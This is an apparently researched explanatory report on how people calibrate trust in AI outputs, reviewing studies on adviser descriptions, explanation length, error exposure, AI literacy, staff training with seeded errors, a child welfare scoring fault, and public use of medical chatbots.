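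Users often first learn about a system from somebody's description of it. In the experiment that accompanied the survey, people identified aircraft with the help of an adviser. They changed their answers more often if they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" than if they were told it was still being tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser. A comparable group of young civilians hardly distinguished between the two advisers.

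Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But they chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, regardless of the description, so the description could not help anyone predict errors in this task. In other settings, extensive testing is a reasonable sign of accuracy if the claim of testing is true and the tests covered cases like the user's.

### Length and fluency

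Users also judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated as a probability from its internal scores and did not show to participants.

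Researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one had received the higher estimate of being correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models' internal scores contained useful information about errors that their explanations did not convey.

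In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in both right and wrong answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling them apart. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

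The wording had more useful effects. Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, and achieving the same benefit in practice would depend on developers making models express doubt when their internal confidence is low.

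Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the size of this error is a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect more. This selection is less of a problem for the finding about length, because the researchers spread the different lengths evenly across the same questions. However, all three models are now old, and newer ones write differently.

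Speed may have a similar effect to length. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people, especially novices, to check their work. Someone who gets stuck three times while working out a tax bill knows the result may be wrong, but gets no such warning when a chatbot produces a figure in two seconds.

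### What people learn from errors they see

Algorithm aversion can set in after even minor mistakes, at least with simple algorithms. Generative AI complicates this because it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard, a pattern researchers call its "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to errors on easy and hard tasks.

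The participants were 577 US adults, recruited online to reflect the population's mix of age, gender and race. They first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project plans. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed and then saw the result. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The researchers had planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then saw a summary of how many errors the tool had made.

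In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so a bid roughly measures how likely they think they are to succeed.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Best bid at the success rate shown |
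|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the reward multiplied by the success rate in the demonstrations. This is the best bid for someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the success rate to stay the same. It falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Seeing errors lowered bids, but apparently by less than a third as much as the evidence justified.

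This comparison is rough because participants now had to write the prompts themselves. They may have doubted their ability, disliked the risk or not wanted the effort. Any of these would lower the bids, and some would also shrink the differences between groups. The experiment also does not test algorithm aversion directly, since every participant saw at least one error and nobody watched a human make the same mistakes.

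Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because errors on simple diagrams are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect remains possible. A questionnaire also showed some sign of an effect, with errors on simple diagrams lowering people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on complex ones did.

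These averages combine bids on simple and complex new diagrams, so they do not show whether people learned where the tool fails. A participant who had seen errors only on complex diagrams should bid high for simple ones and low for complex ones. Their average could equal that of someone who bid a moderate amount every time.

In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on simple diagrams than after seeing five on complex ones. After five errors on simple diagrams, they also bid about 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely. One explanation is that people who have never heard of AI's odd failures take a mistake on a simple diagram as a sign of general incompetence. The effect appeared only in the five-error groups, and although the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons,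 a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of a user's expectations to explain why task difficulty mattered so little overall. Alignment is how well the tool's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, which is very unlike a human, but people know this pattern well and rely on calculators without hesitation. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations were right needs fewer examples. Experience can also produce clarity about a tool that behaves unexpectedly, especially if its pattern of errors is easy to see.

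In the experiment, errors always fell at one end of a visible scale from simple to complex, so both patterns were easy to see. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with errors that are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors are hard to predict. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is still untested. Clarity, as they define it, also differs from calibration, because a user can be certain but wrong about a tool's limits.

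### Judging joint work

People who produce an answer with an AI system also have to judge the quality of the joint result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance test for US law schools, and required them to prompt ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. Participants expected to solve 15.96 problems on average but solved 12.98. Afterwards, they estimated that they had solved 16.50, which was slightly further from their actual score than their initial prediction.

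Participants also estimated that the AI alone would solve 16.54 problems, almost exactly their estimate for themselves. More than half scored 14, 15 or 16. Many had probably submitted ChatGPT's answers and judged their own work by how accurate they thought ChatGPT was.

Koch (2026) builds on these results in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, arguing that people who use AI judge themselves by the improved output, while their understanding improves much less and their calibration stagnates or worsens. People can normally learn something about their ability from the quality of their work, but AI lets a beginner produce work that looks expert. Koch considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that AI amplifies the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their performance most. Independent feedback or knowledge of the subject should reduce the problem.

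Most of the direct evidence comes from Fernandes and colleagues. In their first study, people with AI scored about three points higher than an earlier sample without it, but the comparison was not randomised. Koch reports that a second study had 452 participants. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, half of them worked without AI, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that the AI users scored higher but still overestimated their results by a significant margin.

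Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, which is important to Koch's case, but this finding depends on their statistical model. In the raw averages of the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Such a gap can arise even if everyone is equally bad at judging themselves, because low scorers have more room to overestimate, so a model is needed to tell whether low scorers are actually worse at it.

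The other evidence supports parts of the argument. Koch cites a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students, in which a chatbot improved practice results by 48% but left students 17% worse than a control group in later tests without it. This shows that students learned less, but not that they failed to notice it. Koch also cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted, so inflated self-assessment can also cause underreliance. Koch describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and acknowledges that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task.

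Using AI does not always lead people to overestimate their performance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment, compared how well 704 people in five groups, including one without AI, predicted their scores on a final test. On average, people underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help, on a scale where the largest possible error was six points. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in these predictions or in how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Overestimation may depend on the task and on whether people are judging finished work or predicting a test score.

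### A little knowledge

Knowing more about AI may not always make people's expectations more accurate. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with no background in AI are wary of it, those with a little defer to it too much, and those with a lot rely on it appropriately.

In one experiment, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser, described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave a judgement that the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. An index of AI background combined two quiz questions, how much people had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25% further up, and fell to 16% at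 the top.

The rise in deference is better supported than the fall. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve with a coefficient of 1.289 for the index and −1.547 for its square, which puts the peak at 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. About three quarters of the observations were below 0.31, so for most people in the sample the curve predicts more deference with more background. The 16% seems to be the curve's value at an index of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the curve gives roughly 19%. The raw averages peak at a lower index, near the middle of the sample, but very few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

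Horowitz and Kahn counted every changed answer as deference, including changes from wrong to right, so more deference does not necessarily mean more overreliance. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. Because backgrounds were not randomly assigned, these people may also differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to advice.

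Kahn and colleagues found that people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, but their analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak among people with a moderate background. The results from Fernandes and colleagues fit better with the idea that knowledge of AI can do harm. People with higher AI literacy scores were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. But the scores were based on self-ratings, and people who rate themselves highly on everything would produce the same correlation even if knowledge of AI did no harm.

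*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives another reason to distrust such ratings. Students who attended an AI literacy workshop handled a language model's answers better in a science task, but their self-reported knowledge and attitudes hardly changed. Their self-reports also did not predict how they used the model or how well they did. Together, these studies suggest that general familiarity with AI does not guarantee caution, but they give little reason to think that learning how a particular system fails makes people worse at using it.

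### Why rare errors teach so little

Experience might eventually correct a mistaken first impression, but a fairly accurate system gives users few errors to learn from. Suppose 100 people each receive 20 outputs from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and they recognise every error. About 36 of them will see no errors, 38 will see one, and 26 will see two or more. If they judge only by these outputs, the first group will think the system never errs, while the last will put its error rate at 10% or higher.

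Most people also miss some errors. The member of the public in the earlier example catches only one in five, so such users see an error rate of 1%, and about 82 of the 100 would notice no error in 20 outputs. Suppose one of them initially thinks the system is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 5%. If they could recognise every error, seeing none in 20 outputs should raise the probability they give to the 1% rate from 50% to 70%. If they catch one error in five, it should rise only to 54%, because they would have missed most errors anyway.

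False alarms make learning even harder. The same member of the public wrongly rejects one correct output in ten. If they checked 100 outputs, they would reject about ten or eleven, only one of which would be wrong. They would then overestimate the error rate and misjudge which outputs to distrust.

Learning where a system errs takes even longer than learning how often it errs. If one request in fifty is of a kind the system handles badly, a user will see about two such cases in 100 requests. Feedback may also arrive too late to be useful. A programmer often finds out within seconds that suggested code does not run, but someone who follows wrong advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for twenty years, and may never connect the loss with the chatbot.

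Better systems make this problem worse because they give users even fewer chances to learn. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer, even if users catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and users catch half of its errors, 5% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and users catch only a tenth of its errors, 1.8% of its outputs are uncaught errors.

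Longer use may not help either. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's problem-solving with AI in three waves. Over time, people used AI more but became less confident in verifying its answers. The gap between how well they thought they did and how well they actually did also grew, especially on complex problems. The study did not assign people to use AI, so it cannot show that AI caused these changes, but we would expect them if people rarely find out which answers were wrong.

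Stronger motivation cannot make up for this missing information. The Next Web described an experiment in which participants received unreliable AI advice. Offering them money raised their accuracy by only seven percentage points and their share of "I don't know" answers by five, and both remained far below the levels without AI.

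## What training changes for staff who use AI at work

An employer can supply much of the feedback that individual users lack. In the earlier example of 100 people with 20 outputs each, about a third saw no errors, but the 2,000 outputs together contained about 100. If these people were clerks who caught and recorded 70% of the errors, their log would have about 70 entries, which might be enough for the employer to see, for example, that the system makes more errors on handwritten forms. An employer can also train people before they start, require certain checks, correct bad habits and have supervisors review doubtful cases. The provider of a public chatbot can do little of this because it rarely learns what people did with the chatbot's answers.

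### What a course can cover

System literacy includes knowing what an output means. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews at a child welfare agency whose staff use a tool that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect. The staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted indirect signs of risk much further in the future. Its designers meant the score to complement the staff's judgement, but staff were unsure how to combine the two. Staff in that position can misuse even an accurate score. The researchers have begun to design training materials with the staff.

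A course should also explain which errors to expect. Stadelmann and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that flags unusual activity but may miss gradual changes, because it has learned to flag only sharp departures from the norm. An analyst who knows this will look for slow changes separately and won't be reassured by the lack of an alarm.

Staff can put too much trust in some signals, such as citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. Those who were right on their own adopted wrong advice 65% of the time when it had a citation and 8% when it did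 not. The study compared answers with and without citations, so the cited ones may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, a course could usefully have staff open each cited source and look for the claim.

Procedural skill is harder to teach in a lecture because it depends on working conditions. A clerk who receives 200 outputs a day and takes two minutes to check each one needs six hours and 40 minutes to check them all. If the employer allows four hours, the clerk has to skip 80 outputs, and somebody should decide in advance which ones. Staff can then practise the procedure at realistic speed, including deciding when to stop checking and whom to ask.

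Practice on seeded errors trains both skills. The trainer mixes known wrong outputs with right ones and afterwards tells staff which errors they missed, so they get feedback in minutes that might otherwise take months. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related exercise for second-year medical students, who attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then practised diagnosis in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

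When staff practise spotting AI errors, the correct outputs matter as much as the wrong ones, because a trainer who counts only the errors caught would give top marks to someone who rejects everything. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts on an art task, and from 51.0% to 43.9% on a task for dermatology professionals. On the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

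Under the checking rule, a course that raises the trained clerk's detection rate from 70% to 90% reduces the expected loss per output from 5.38 to 3.38. But if the course also makes the clerk so suspicious that false rejections rise from 2% to 12.5%, the entire gain disappears.

Trainers should also be careful about ranking individuals. Someone who catches seven of ten seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Results from 50 trainees would probably give the group's average to within about five percentage points, and the employer could use that average in the checking rule.

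### Physicians with AI training

A research group in Lahore, Pakistan, ran two randomised trials with physicians who had taken AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers the first, which enrolled 60 physicians, 58 of whom completed it. After the training, the researchers randomly gave some physicians access to a language model as well as conventional resources, while the others had conventional resources alone. Participants had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded their reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

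Physicians with the language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Those physicians may have rejected good suggestions or written prompts that did not produce them, and the overall score does not show which.

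*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found no significant improvement when physicians received access to a language model, and one proposed explanation was that they lacked prompting skill. Training may therefore have contributed to the large gain, but the two trials had different participants and conditions, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

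The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained physicians would resist AI errors. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

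The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the faulty advice.

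Neither trial measured the effect of training, because neither included an untrained group. In the second trial, trained physicians lost 14 points to planted errors. The course reduced the loss by 11 points if untrained physicians would have lost 25, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and did harm if they would have lost 10. The trial's results are compatible with all three. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of cues about the accuracy of advice, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

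The second trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to AI errors after a 20-hour course. This counts against Stadelmann and colleagues' claim that a basic understanding of machine learning "ensures" realistic expectations of its outputs. The physicians had at least some of that understanding, and the errors still lowered their scores. Errors would presumably be rarer in ordinary work than in the trial, where they appeared in three cases out of six, and this could make them harder to notice.

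Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning wherever it comes from. A physician might have done just as badly after reading the same mistake in a textbook or hearing it from a colleague. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received their recommendations from ChatGPT. To show automation bias in particular, researchers would need a third group that received the same errors from a human consultant.

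Why physicians accept wrong suggestions from ChatGPT affects what their employer should teach, even though the harm to the patient is the same. If they defer to it because they overestimate computers, lessons about how language models fail may help. If any plausible suggestion would have misled them, they need better ways to test a diagnosis, which would also protect them from colleagues' mistakes.

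### Assigning the training at random

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned 313 US adults, recruited online, to either a control group or LLMimic, an exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. Afterwards, the LLMimic group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a short exercise.

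Trust in AI fell by similar amounts, 0.43 points in the LLMimic group and 0.37 in the control group. The researchers suggest this may be because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. If so, people may need only a plain account of those limitations to become more cautious, and acting out a model's training may add little.

The experiment still provides little evidence about staff, because it tested how AI literacy affects persuasion, and its participants were members of the public who had no work to check. The school workshop described earlier also suggests that self-rated literacy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors, so an employer should not judge a course by a self-rating questionnaire.

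An employer with many teams could run a more relevant trial fairly cheaply. It could train half of the teams this month and the rest in three months, and in between compare how the two groups handle the same mix of right and wrong AI outputs. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals because colleagues pass on what they learn. A second test before the remaining teams start training would show whether the effect had faded.

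### A software fault at a child welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a test of how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Staff at the county's hotline decide whether a social worker should investigate each report of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the scoring tool described above, which used public records to predict whether a child would later be removed from home or become the subject of another report. The tool displayed a score from 1 to 20, and a removal score of 18 or more also triggered a flag. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report.

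The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. More than half of the investigated reports in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second. The staff evidently used information that the displayed score did not reflect.

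Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though they had to go to a supervisor to drop a report.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the data by comparing reports that should have had the same score, taking into account the month, the member of staff and the type of allegation. The odds that staff requested an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, even though a low score should make a report seem less urgent. But the fault did not affect reports at random. Those with scores that were too low were apparently riskier than even their correct scores indicated, and they led to services more often.

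The data therefore can't show how well staff would cope with random faults, though they do show that staff did not simply follow the number on the screen. Investigation outcomes are available only for the reports that staff sent on, so the record may be missing some serious cases that staff dropped.

The second analysis is less encouraging about mistaken flags. Staff seemed more likely to send mistakenly flagged reports for investigation than comparable reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 mistakenly flagged reports, and neither result met the researchers' strict test of significance. Still, staff plausibly gave way sometimes when disagreeing with the tool meant extra work. An employer who wants staff to override wrong outputs should make sure overriding is not much harder than agreeing.

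De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons the staff did well. Staff could listen to the caller and consult the original records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. The researchers could not test either explanation, and they question whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. New staff might benefit from handling some cases without the score before they start using it.

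Staff may make good decisions on individual cases without discovering a fault in the system. Staff saw only a score, and the researchers think staff might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs behind it. The researchers also warn that a neat summary could have discouraged staff from opening the original records. A log of overrides is another way to find such faults. If staff had noted "score too low, prior history missing" on enough reports, somebody reading the log might have checked the database.

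### Health workers with little support

The hotline staff had records and supervisors to turn to, while many of India's community health workers have limited training and little supervision. Nearly a million of these workers, called ASHAs, advise rural families on matters such as vaccination and pregnancy. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot. Each ASHA decided whether to follow four pieces of advice, and half of the advice in the study was wrong.

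When official guidance gave a clear answer, such as the age for a vaccination, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice. They followed 61.7% of the wrong advice in more ambiguous situations, such as when a family opposes a hospital birth. These women averaged almost 15 years' experience, but none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

How often participants followed wrong advice depended heavily on how the chatbot presented itself. When it told stories about fellow ASHAs, they followed 90% of its wrong advice in clear cases and all of it in ambiguous ones. Those rates were only 9.1% and 7.1% when it used the formal voice of the health department. The last two figures appear to represent one decision out of 11 and one out of 14, so the true rates could be much higher.

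The ASHAs strongly preferred the friendly version and liked the official one least. Several said its formal tone made them slow down or think back to their training, but that effect might wear off once they were used to it. An official tone could also do more harm if staff learned to trust it and the advice was then wrong.

One participant accepted false advice about a missed measles and rubella vaccination because she thought it might be a new rule she had not been taught. An employer can guard against this by announcing every rule change through a single channel that staff know. If a chatbot mentions an unfamiliar rule, staff can check it there.

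Wadhwa and colleagues focus on overreliance because they consider it more harmful than underreliance in this setting. An ASHA who rejects correct advice can still fall back on her training or ask a colleague, whereas one who follows wrong advice may fail to refer a woman with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But rejecting correct advice to refer her would have the same result, so which error does more harm depends on the advice and on what the worker does instead.

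Their figures also show how much the balance depends on the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and ASHAs respond as they did in the clear cases. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, they would follow about 29 wrong ones and reject about 145 right ones. Overreliance would then do more harm in total only if following a piece of wrong advice did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice. That may well be true in maternal health, but probably not in routine paperwork.

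The interviews also show how a supervisor can deter staff from reporting mistakes in an error log. One ASHA typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100, apologised and asked how to correct it. Her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. Staff who expect this treatment won't report that they followed wrong advice from an AI system, even though an organisation could learn most from those reports.

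### When checking becomes routine

A careful reviewer may become less careful after approving several hundred correct outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people without real influence over a task become bored and start to approve things mechanically. Automation can also take away the ordinary cases staff used to practise on, so they may be out of practice when a difficult one arrives. Supervision may help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that having to answer for one's decisions reduces automation bias.

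Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on how users' habits change with experience. The company analysed millions of interactions with its AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf. One of its products, Claude Code, writes and edits software. It needs the user's approval for each action by default, but users can let it act without asking.

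According to Blockchain News, new users automatically approved everything an AI agent did in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

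This could be a sensible use of attention. Someone who clicks "approve" 300 times a day may read very little of what they approve, and could catch more errors by concentrating on a few important steps. It could also be a decline in vigilance, with the extra interruptions catching only the obvious errors. The figures do not include how many errors users missed, so they cannot settle which explanation is right. Anthropic adds that some users may have changed the default setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

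Employers can measure vigilance directly by continuing to seed errors after the course ends. If a system is wrong once in 500 outputs, a clerk who reviews 50 a day will meet a real error about once every two weeks. Adding one seeded error per 50 outputs gives the clerk one to find each working day, so the employer can notice early if the detection rate falls. The software must remove every seeded output before anybody acts on it. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, or staff will learn to recognise only the trainer's style.

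A clerk's detection rate may fall through no fault of their own, because the workload has grown or real errors have become harder to see. More training will do little for a clerk who has 40 seconds for a check that takes two minutes.

### Co-learning labs

Stadelmann and colleagues propose co-learning labs, which would make practice with an AI system a regular part of work. Staff would act out realistic situations, including stressful ones, with the system they use on the job, and learn when its recommendations tend to be reliable. Developers would use recordings of the exercises to adjust the model to the team, for example by putting first the information that a particular user tends to overlook. The organisation could also use records from the labs to improve its procedures for referring doubtful cases.

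The researchers' main example is a military rescue team that has to decide within seconds whether an injured person is the missing colleague or part of an ambush. The team leader would have practised such rescues with the same AI system and would know in which surroundings it tends to make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this military version is speculative, but a European research project is developing the underlying idea for people who operate critical infrastructure networks.

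Unlike ordinary staff training, adjusting the model would require the organisation to measure the error rate again, as with any model update, and staff might have to revise the expectations they formed in the last exercise. A model adjusted to one person may also work less well for the colleague who takes over the shift.

The system may also learn the team's mistakes. If staff reject a correct recommendation in the lab and developers treat that as feedback, the adjusted model may stop making it. The team would then see fewer disagreements, which would look like progress. To avoid this, somebody has to establish the right answer independently before developers use the feedback.

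Stadelmann and colleagues speculate that soldiers would be more likely to follow an assistant's ethical recommendations if they could lose the assistant by ignoring it too often. This could encourage overreliance, because soldiers would have a reason to accept advice they believe is wrong.

Nobody has yet shown that such labs help staff catch more errors than a course with seeded errors and a well-kept log, which would cost much less. A fair comparison would give both groups the same amount of practice and test them on new cases, first with the model they trained on and then with an updated version.

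## Why members of the public find AI errors hard to detect

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has taken no course, has never practised finding deliberately planted errors, and has no supervisor to ask about a doubtful answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that laypeople also have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing one diagnosis against another. They therefore have little to check an answer against and cannot easily judge how reliable the system is for their case.

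The provider can only partly address this, because a public chatbot has no fixed set of tasks. An employer whose clerks use a tool for insurance claims can measure its error rate on those claims. A chatbot provider receives questions about pensions, parking fines and sick pets, many of them unforeseen, and an overall error rate would average across them all. Health questions are common and have been studied a lot. Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?* reports a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which roughly a quarter of US adults said they had used an AI tool for health.

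### The same chatbots with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people handle medical problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and asked them to respond as if they were that patient at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had prepared the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

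The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines their results with the control group's figures from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

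| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing the level of care. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

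In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario. This gap of about 26 percentage points seems to be mostly because the chatbots did not have all the details. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 percentage points less often than the chatbots had mentioned one.

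Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing details, since patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

The second loss occurred because participants could not tell the chatbots' good suggestions from their bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given a correct answer about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement added very little.

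However, the gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the damage. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, where each answer was a single option. Even a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would have chosen the wrong level in about 44% of cases, although that figure includes near misses, such as choosing a routine appointment instead of an urgent one.

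Participants caught some errors. Bean and colleagues saw users steer conversations away from the chatbot's mistakes, and one user seemed to hold back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. People can detect some errors without medical knowledge, such as when one chatbot recommended "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, to a participant in Britain. But two participants explained their choices in ways that suggested they thought of the chatbot as a person, and one of them noted that it had seemed pretty confident.

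### How the user changes the error rate

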